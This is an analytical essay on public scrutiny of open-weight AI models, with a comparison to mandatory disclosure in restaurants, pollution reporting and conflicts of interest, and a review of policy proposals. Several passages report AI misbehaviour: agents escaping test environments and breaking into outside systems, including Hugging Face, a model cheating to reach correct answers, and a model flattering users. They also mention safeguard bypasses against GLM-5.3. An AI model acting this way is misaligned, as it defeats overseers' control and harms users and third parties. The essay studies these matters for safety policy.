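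Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) assessed GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September, about a month after the model's weights were released. They found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to criminals, though defenders could use the model too.

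Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells closed models and could lose customers to a cheaper open model that does similar work. Its staff also chose the attacks and used their own product as the comparison. Z.ai described its protections in August, before Anthropic's tests, so it was not responding to these figures.

Other evaluators support Anthropic's findings on the model's capability. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment, published on 17 September, that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security company Irregular found that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions (Pogorelec, *Open-weight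 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

The figure of 64% to 100% comes from Anthropic's own tests, but anyone with the weights can check it.

The second and third conditions of the many-eyes argument hold for a model this prominent. Within about two months, at least four organisations had examined it and found problems. These were two government bodies, a competitor and a security company, none of which depended on volunteers. The final condition is harder to meet, because attackers had the weights for almost three weeks before CAISI published anything, and Z.ai can improve its next model but not the copies people already have.

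The two-week delay suggests that open developers can do some safety work before release if they choose. CAISI had reported in July that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks, and Z.ai announced its precautions for GLM-5.3 a month later. The report may have influenced the company, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

### When outsiders repair a model

Outsiders can sometimes repair an open-weight model. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and users quickly noticed that it dodged questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government or repeated the official position. The American search company Perplexity had experts identify about 300 such subjects and retrained the model to answer questions about them factually. It published the weights of the retrained model, R1 1776, in February.

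If R1 had been closed, Perplexity could only have complained or changed supplier. It also had good reason to pay for the work because it wanted to use R1 in its own product. Outsiders are most likely to fix flaws that, like this one, bother the people who run the model.

Can Rager and colleagues later tested a smaller R1 1776 model and found that the repair held up well in the uncompressed version, but that a compressed version again gave refusals in line with official Chinese positions. Many people run compressed copies to save memory, and a company that tested only the uncompressed version could easily miss the change.

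DeepSeek doesn't seem to have adopted Perplexity's repair in its own models. In September 2025, CAISI found that they still repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as US models did. The correction therefore reached only people who switched to Perplexity's version. When LAION cleaned its own dataset, by contrast, the corrected version became the official one, and new users got it by default. New users of OLMo likewise get the warning about legal advice that the Allen Institute added to the model card after the DEF CON contest.

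### Incidents at closed developers

With closed models, outsiders often have to wait for the developer to report a problem. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most had happened in May or June. OpenAI decided what to publish and when, and nobody outside the company can check whether the list is complete.

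Open models can help the victim of an attack investigate it. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but their safeguards stopped them from examining some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

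Open weights can also reveal such behaviour before it harms anyone. By mid-August, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed cases in which agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* noted that independent researchers had disclosed a similar escape by Kimi K3.

Closed developers allow some outside research. Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, as saying that some companies offer special access to researchers working on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. The companies may have good reasons for caution, but by choosing who gets access, they help decide which problems outsiders can study.

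Closed developers can notice some problems more easily than open ones. OpenAI can record what its agents do on its own systems, while Z.ai can't see what GLM-5.3 does on other people's computers. If an agent built on GLM-5.3 deletes a company's files, the public will hear about it only if the company reports it. OpenAI's 19 published cases therefore don't show that its agents misbehave more than open ones, and a short list from an open developer would not be reassuring.

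The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents can also achieve less for open models, because their developers may know only what users choose to tell them. Developers of closed models can often detect incidents themselves.

### Problems nobody found

In each of these cases, somebody examined a released dataset or model, found a problem and published it. A flaw that nobody finds leaves no case report, so a released model with a hidden flaw has the same public record as a safe one. Counting successful discoveries can't show how often public scrutiny works, because the count leaves out the flaws that scrutiny missed.

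The cases are also a biased sample because they involve prominent datasets and models. LAION-5B was the largest dataset of its kind, and AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the open-weight model most capable at hacking. American policy directed CAISI towards leading Chinese models. The cases are therefore weak evidence about the millions of obscure models on Hugging Face.

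Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was public, so the dataset now has a worse reputation than private datasets that may contain the same images. Developers who fear similar publicity might keep their data secret.

The computer scientist David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes this as a warning for open-weight developers in particular, since they can't reverse a release if the tests missed a danger.

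Researchers could at least estimate how much they are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams could audit the same model separately in a similar way. If they find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15 and they share 5, the estimated total is 60 flaws. Together they have found 30 different flaws, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. If both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low, so the result is better read as a minimum.

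The method needs full audits from two teams, each with a list of individual flaws. The published evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly give scores and refusal rates, which can't be matched flaw by flaw. Somebody would also have to pay for a second audit after another team had already done one.

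## What mandatory disclosure achieved in other regulated fields

Case reports on AI models can't show how much harm disclosure prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. For decades, governments have required restaurants, factories and doctors to disclose information, and researchers have compared people and places with and without such rules. These laws are an imperfect match for an open-release exemption, because most of them added a duty to disclose and kept existing safety duties.

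### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. Los Angeles County had long inspected restaurants without making them display the results. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a letter grade, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to put the card in the window.

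The economists Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. The cards also gave restaurants a financial reason to be clean, because an A now brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, whereas revenue had not depended on hygiene scores before. Higher scores could mean that inspectors had become more generous, so the most important result was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness compared with the rest of California.

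That result influenced governments around the world. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, counted nearly 30 jurisdictions that had adopted grading since the result was published. In 61% of the debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness. Ho and colleagues had accepted the result themselves until they planned a trial of grading around Seattle and realised that hospital admissions there varied too much for them to detect even a 20% fall.

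Later researchers collected more years of data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state just before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. Much of the outbreak apparently came from a single egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and fell for the rest of the decade. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, after the peak, and their comparison group included northern California, which had escaped the outbreak. Neighboring Orange County had no restaurant grades, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, twice the fall in Los Angeles.

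The original statistical model made matters worse. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with other places, and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, that restaurant hygiene should not affect. If F and D are the changes in the logarithm of admissions for foodborne and other digestive illness, the effect of grading should be

(F in Los Angeles − F elsewhere) − (D in Los Angeles − D elsewhere)

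But they modeled both kinds of illness as following the same trend elsewhere, when in fact one fell and the other rose. The table shows how this affects the estimate when the comparison group is the rest of southern California.

| Model | F, Los Angeles | F, elsewhere | D, Los Angeles | D, elsewhere | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared trend elsewhere | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
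| Separate trends | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

An effect of −0.28 means about 24% fewer admissions, and 0.02 is indistinguishable from zero. (The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Ho and colleagues also applied the original model to the rest of southern California as if it had introduced grades in 1998. They found an equally large "effect" there, even though the region had not introduced grades that year.

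The effect remains in some comparisons after the model is corrected. Mandatory grading was still associated with about 18% fewer admissions when the comparison was with all of California over the original years. The estimate fell to about 10%, and lost statistical significance, only when Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

In their published reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California. They agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. Southern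 California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and inspectors needed months to visit every restaurant in Los Angeles alone, yet the model shows a full-sized effect across the region in the first quarter of 1998.

The two teams therefore reached opposite conclusions about one policy mainly because they chose different years and different neighbours for comparison. The outbreak seems the better explanation for the fall, but the grades may still have prevented some illness. In an earlier summary of their work, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect. Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, so one outbreak can hide a large effect from the grades.

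Nobody in this dispute re-examined the findings on scores and revenue, so they still stand. Work in San Francisco also suggests that customers and restaurants respond to posted scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive a second.

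But a grade's reliability depends on the quality of the inspection. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in the grading systems. In New York, inspectors' scoring differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress required manufacturers to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting law set no limit on releases, but earlier pollution limits stayed in force.

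Reported releases of the chemicals listed from the start fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. Publicity probably contributed. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the first set of data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies with the largest share-price falls then cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

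Some of the reported decline was not a real fall in releases. The law lets companies estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a plant that uses less than a threshold amount of a chemical doesn't have to report it. Lori Bennear estimated that plants dropping below the thresholds could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that companies had reported large falls in lead and nitric acid, but the measured concentrations did not show similar falls.

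Other pollution controls changed while companies were reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, an international treaty phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Environmental Protection Agency ran a voluntary programme to cut 17 of the inventory's listed chemicals. The reporting law also applied to the whole country at once, so researchers have no unaffected region to compare. The inventory is fair evidence that publicity can put pressure on companies, but weak evidence of how much pollution that pressure prevented.

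### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

A doctor who recommends a drug may receive payments from its manufacturer. Regulators often tolerate such conflicts of interest if the adviser discloses them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosure can make the advice worse.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes their first experiment in detail. Some of the 147 students briefly saw a jar of coins from a distance and guessed its value, earning more for accurate guesses. Others examined the jar closely and gave the guessers written advice. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. The jars held $18.16 on average.

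| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advice by another $4. Guesses were only about $2.50 further from the advice than before, so the warning did not offset the extra exaggeration. The average guess was almost exactly right, but only because students tended to undervalue the coins. Individual guesses were further off.

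Cain and colleagues then ran a version with 261 people and real house prices, where advisers had better information and kept the same partner throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $236,000 when their conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested two explanations for why advisers exaggerate after a disclosure. Advisers may expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

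Sunita Sah, a behavioural scientist at Cornell, repeated the house-price experiment and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. She found little evidence that it changed recipients' estimates, but when she combined her data with the original results, recipients lost money overall. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again and let advisers build reputations. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients.

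In other experiments, however, disclosure reduced bias when advisers could earn a reputation and recipients learned the true values, or when recipients could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, attribute the difference to how easily recipients could catch a lie. In the experiments where disclosure helped, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so advice outside it was plainly dishonest. A real doctor can usually defend a biased recommendation as an honest judgement. Cain co-wrote the original studies and so has an interest in this argument, but the argument fits both sets of results.

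Disclosure can also pressure the listener. In Sah's *The paradox of disclosure* (2023), a man on a ferry offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. With no recommendation, 8% took the ticket. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did. They trusted him less but didn't want to seem suspicious of him or cost him the bonus.

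A more careful disclosure avoids that pressure but may not achieve much. The Cleveland Clinic sent patients a letter about their doctor's industry payments before an appointment. In a randomised trial with about 1,900 patients, 57% of those surveyed knew about the conflict of interest, but the letters had no significant effect on trust or missed appointments.

### When disclosure works, in theory

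In their influential book *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that mandatory disclosure works only if people can understand the information when they make a decision and it matters enough to change what they do. Companies must then notice the change and respond by improving. Their model case was Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades. The dispute over hospital admissions weakens that example, but the steps they describe still explain why a grade in a window might work better than a long report.

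Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers ask for the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well. All of this rarely happens when ordinary people face complicated, unfamiliar choices. Each new form also leaves people with less attention for the others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it looks helpful and costs the government little.

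A disclosure may work even if most people don't read it. The law professor Richard Craswell distinguished disclosures that help each reader choose from those that push sellers to improve. The second kind may need only enough attentive customers, or one critical newspaper, to make sellers worry. Ryan Bubb, reviewing the later book, argued that the best design remained an open question. He also wondered why grading had apparently reduced illness more in Los Angeles than elsewhere. The salmonella outbreak is a likely reason.

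Results from other fields are mixed. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but only minimally. Another found that report cards on heart surgery left patients worse off overall because hospitals became more selective about whom they treated.

### Adding disclosure or replacing a duty

Los Angeles kept its hygiene rules and inspections when it introduced restaurant grades, and factories still had to obey pollution limits after they began reporting their releases. Neither case shows what would happen if disclosure replaced rules or inspections.

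Disclosure of conflicts of interest comes closer to replacing other obligations, since a doctor can often keep a payment by disclosing it. Cain and Banker suggest that the most serious danger may be that people rely on disclosure and stop trying to reduce the conflicts themselves.

American law on dietary supplements offers a clearer example. Since 1994, supplement ingredients have not needed the approval that food additives need before sale. A maker can also claim that a product supports some function of the body, if the label carries a disclaimer that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hasn't evaluated the claim. The FDA banned ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss products, only in 2004, after thousands of reports of harm, including deaths. Customers could not have learned of ephedra's risks from the disclaimer, though one product is not enough evidence to judge whether the lighter rules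 made supplements more dangerous overall.

### Lessons for open models

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main objection is much weaker when the readers are experts. A researcher who downloads a model wants more detail than a diner, who wants a single letter grade. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho similarly favoured publishing detailed inspection data so that specialists could check the grading system.

Experts can still ignore what they read. Lab Manager's *Study* describes research in which disclosing authors' conflicts of interest did not change how journal reviewers judged their papers. Experts can also be slow to check a finding. The Los Angeles finding was famous and shaped policy in many countries, but nearly 15 years passed before anyone re-examined the effect on illness, partly because hospital data were hard to get, an access problem that open weights remove for people studying AI models.

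The advice experiments suggest that open models have an advantage. Disclosure worked best when recipients could prove that an adviser had lied, and anyone with a model's weights can test the developer's claims about how the model behaves. But the developer has to make a specific claim first, and the EU exemption doesn't require developers to publish any test results.

The restaurant evidence applies less well to AI. County inspectors assigned the grades, so someone competent had already checked the restaurants. Diners could protect themselves by eating elsewhere. People attacked by a criminal using an open model had no part in choosing it, like the neighbours of a polluting factory. Pressure on the developer would have to come from investors, journalists, business customers or regulators, and a company that gives its model away has less revenue to lose.

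Moral licensing is a more speculative worry. A developer might test less carefully because users can examine the weights themselves, but nobody seems to have studied this. Sah's experiments with working advisers suggest the effect would depend on professional norms, since disclosure improved their advice where the norm was to put clients first and worsened it where the norm favoured profit.

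## Proposals for tying legal relief to scrutiny

A government could grant an open-release exemption only after someone competent has examined the model, instead of granting it automatically on publication. Several recent proposals contain parts of such a rule, although most are mainly about whether to restrict open-weight models at all.

### The open-weight letter

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a Microsoft-hosted open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter was prompted by Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had surprised Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of leading American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese models like it.

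Most of the signatories' reasons are economic. Startups and universities can build on an open model without training their own, competition lowers prices, and customers don't depend on a single supplier. The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and closed models can also fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

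They also argue that transparency can be more secure than secrecy because more people can look for flaws, and they cite open-source software as evidence. They ask the government to give researchers and startups more computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

The letter doesn't ask for an exemption from testing. Public money for evaluation tools would help with the second and third conditions by making it easier for competent people to look for flaws and find them. The signatories' wish for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" is a harder problem. If that means waiting until somebody gets hurt, the protection will come too late for copies that people have already saved. If a laboratory test can demonstrate the harm, the signatories may disagree with their critics less than they seem to.

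Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run them, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers, and Hugging Face hosts the files. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way, since its best models are closed. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as opposing open models.

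### Amodei's case for testing every capable model

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement the company published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using those with dangerous capabilities would not make anyone safer, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

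Amodei wants governments to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks testing should determine whether open models are more dangerous. He accepts that the rule would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to it.

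He agrees with the signatories on access and customer control, and partly on competition, but rejects their assumption that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. In that case, even immediate discovery of the danger would not prevent the harm. The likelihood of this scenario is disputed. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists other things an attacker would need, including practical skill, a laboratory and materials, and notes that closed models can provide much of the same written help.

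Rules that slow down open competitors could benefit Anthropic. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses the company of seeking "regulatory capture" by using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. The accusation is stronger if each developer must pay for expensive tests than if the government pays and exempts small developers. Even then, the rules would still cover a startup whose model comes close to the best, and the cost would be a greater burden for the startup than for Anthropic.

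### Slater's test of knowledge and control

Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that the law should match each actor's duties to what that actor knows and controls. A developer shouldn't have to monitor what strangers do with its software, but Slater says explicitly that being "open" is no reason for exemption.

Slater's main example is a 2025 California law that requires operating system providers to ask users their age when they set up an account and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but many versions of Linux are made by volunteers and have no central accounts, so the volunteers would have had to redesign them. After open-source groups objected, legislators excluded anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado adopted a similar rule.

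The revised law uses an open licence as a proxy for lack of control. That is probably accurate for a volunteer project, but a company could publish its operating system under an open licence and still run user accounts for millions of customers. The EU's exemption for AI models has the same weakness, because a developer that releases a model under an open licence controls it completely until then. Slater's principle, applied to AI, would make the developer responsible for testing the model before release but not for monitoring private copies afterwards. Companies that host the model or build products with it would have duties over the parts they control.

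Slater also warns that open-source projects often lack the legal and technical staff to take part when lawmakers write such rules. A duty that looks modest to a large company may be badly designed for a small one because nobody from a small company helped write it.

### Antitrust relief in return for open releases

American AI companies say antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, prevents them from working together on security. An article in Just Security describes in-house lawyers who will not let their companies' researchers contact those at other companies because the law is too unclear. The companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a rule protecting them from liability if they meet certain conditions.

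The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that would let AI companies cooperate with rivals against security threats, including model theft and distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. In return, a company that claims the safe harbour would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank mainly wants to give developers an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek.

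The proposal rewards openness without giving up safety testing, because it offers companies relief from antitrust law and requires an evaluation in return. A competent evaluator would examine each model before the public could download it, and outside researchers would then get weights that the leading companies now keep private. Small developers would have no new duties unless they claimed the safe harbour, although they might have to compete with free models from much richer companies.

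A fixed schedule could pressure the evaluators. If a model is due in March and they find a problem in February, the company, its customers and perhaps the government will want the release to go ahead. The evaluators would need the power to delay it and a source of income that doesn't depend on approving it. The bargain also excludes companies that don't want antitrust relief, among them the Chinese developers whose models it is meant to replace.

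These proposals depend on the government being willing to grant a safe harbour in exchange for scrutiny, and it may not be. In October 2026, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies wanted a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development, and that the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out.

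### Lower thresholds for open frontier models

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote the most detailed framework for open-weight developers, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, for Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, and Z.ai, the open-weight developer of GLM-5.3. The framework recommends treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

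They argue that developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after retraining. An ordinary user may not know how to remove the model's safeguards, but a professional team can remove them once and publish the result for everyone else. Developers should also, in their view, consider how well society could withstand the harm, for example by patching software quickly. This second factor is hard to apply to a worldwide release, because a model that is tolerable in a well-defended country is equally available to people attacking a poorly defended one.

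The framework sorts models into zones:

- **Green:** the developer may release the weights fully, because the risk is acceptable even if someone maliciously retrains the model.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, with additional protections.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

The depth of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, including an external audit. One that equals them needs standard evaluations, and one well below them needs only simplified checks. Auditors of open models should get full access to the weights and internal states, and should try to break the safeguards by retraining the models.

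Measured against the six conditions, the framework arranges for competent people to examine models before release and gives them better tools for finding flaws. It also allows time for repairs, although few repairs last. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples can defeat the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a filtering method that needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also cites a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. Because filtering happens before training, a developer who learns of the danger only afterwards may have to retrain the model from scratch.

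The framework covers only models near the frontier, so it largely spares small developers. Its main weakness is that it is voluntary. Z.ai helped write the standard and decides whether its own models meet it. The framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example to follow, yet Anthropic's researchers got past that model's safeguards in most of their simulated tests.

Comparing each model with those already available also allows small increases in capability to add up. If every developer may release a model 5% more capable than the best existing one, ten such releases in a row will raise capability by 63%. Tse and colleagues recognise that small risks can accumulate and recommend periodic reviews of the trend. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to justify releasing gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes that justification as relying on a moving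 target with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations, so a company can pay for voluntary testing and still not keep the capability out of circulation.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also get outside scrutiny before giving up control. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the approach of an American company that has published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It proposes several kinds of access that a developer can offer before publication:

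1. Selected defenders query the model, look for weaknesses in their own systems and patch them.
2. Vetted defenders retrain it to build protective tools.
3. Vetted safety researchers inspect the weights and internal workings.
4. The public uses a hosted version while the developer watches for misuse.

The developer makes the weights public only if the evidence from these steps supports doing so. During these steps, it can withdraw access or replace the model. OpenAI similarly restored the previous version of its closed GPT-4o model in April 2025, after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

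Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the model's rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking knowledge, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests, since anyone with the weights could do the same. The retrained versions were no more dangerous than open models already available, so the company published the weights.

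Staged release probably does more to meet the six conditions than any other design here, because testers can find a flaw and the developer can repair it before copies of the model are in circulation. But it takes time, and hosting a large model costs money that a university group may not have. Thinking Machines has an interest in the idea because it sells Tinker, a service for retraining hosted models, and presents it as one of the intermediate steps. The company hasn't yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage. A law would have to specify that evidence, or a developer could call any short preview a staged release.

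### Protecting researchers and handling their reports

People who test models without permission risk a lawsuit or a suspended account. A legal safe harbour would protect them if they act in good faith, for example by avoiding damage and reporting flaws responsibly. *FLARE-AI* notes that American copyright law already has limited exceptions for research on protected systems. The EU and the OECD have promoted similar protections for researchers who follow authorised disclosure rules.

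This protection makes it safer for researchers to examine models and report flaws, and it costs a small developer almost nothing. With open models, it matters mainly when researchers publish their findings, since they can already test downloaded weights in private. Lawmakers would have to decide what responsible reporting means for weights that nobody can withdraw. In ordinary software, researchers keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready. If no patch will ever reach the downloaded copies of a model, waiting only gives potential victims less time to prepare, but publishing immediately may teach attackers the method.

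Researchers also need somewhere to send reports. Relief could depend on the developer naming a contact, acknowledging reports by a deadline and publishing what it did about them. DeepSeek and Alibaba earned no points for monitoring after release in the 2025 transparency index, so the requirement would change what some important developers do. It would take little work for a developer who receives two reports a year, but a popular volunteer project could receive more than it can handle, as open-source maintainers have with AI-generated reports.

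A shared public register would help with the volume and the gaps in the evidence. Existing registers are fragmented. The AI Incident Database collects publicly reported harms, while the AI Vulnerability Database takes cases that users submit. If developers had to enter confirmed flaws in one place, researchers could measure how long flaws in models persist, as they have for Linux, though only for flaws that somebody has found.

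### Paying for audits

An audit requirement solves the volunteer's dilemma by making someone responsible for looking for dangers. Prizes also attract testers, as they did for the DEF CON and gpt-oss contests, but they don't make anyone responsible for covering every danger.

If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who fails too many models will lose business. Paying auditors from a public fund or a levy on large developers would weaken the incentive to be lenient, and could cover audits for small developers who cannot afford them. The regulator could also assign auditors itself.

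Capacity is the next difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require evaluation by CAISI. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so the rule's effect would depend on the agency's staffing. CAISI took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2. At that pace, one team could assess about 17 models a year. If developers submitted 25, eight would be released untested.

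The Institute suggests that because there are only about five leading companies, a government evaluator might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. That may be right for those companies, but an audit condition on open-weight models would cover many more developers, often in other countries, and would probably need private auditors as well.

### Duties on hosting platforms

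Most people get open models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope. A law could require these platforms to check that a model has the documents its exemption depends on, pass safety warnings to people who downloaded it, and remove versions altered to comply with harmful requests. Hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone have appeared since its release, according to Transformer.

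The platforms are best placed to help with the fifth condition, getting repairs to users. They can make a corrected version the default and tell users of derived models that the original had a flaw. Their reach is limited because people also share files elsewhere. Tse and colleagues also note that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

MacCarthy (2026) goes further in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, arguing that safety reviews are ineffective unless the government bans models that fail, and that it could enforce a ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. Determined criminals might still get the weights, but most companies and ordinary users would avoid them. This is more plausible for a large model, which needs expensive computers to run, than for one that fits on a laptop. MacCarthy acknowledges that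 the US would need China's cooperation to reach companies and servers abroad.

A cautious platform might refuse any model it hasn't had time to check, which would hurt small developers. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, so a duty to review every upload would either produce superficial reviews or stop most people from publishing. Limiting the strictest checks to models above a certain capability level would avoid much of this problem.

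### Would testing before release suppress openness?

Outside researchers can study a model's weights only if someone publishes them. If testing becomes slow, expensive or legally risky, developers may keep their models closed, and the public will lose the scrutiny the rule was supposed to encourage. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warns that restrictions on open models would fall mainly on startups and other businesses that build on them. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner objects to requiring federal permission before Americans publish weights, and to making developers indefinitely liable for what strangers build. It supports transparency about serious security incidents and public funding for independent security research, so some of the designs above might be consistent with its position.

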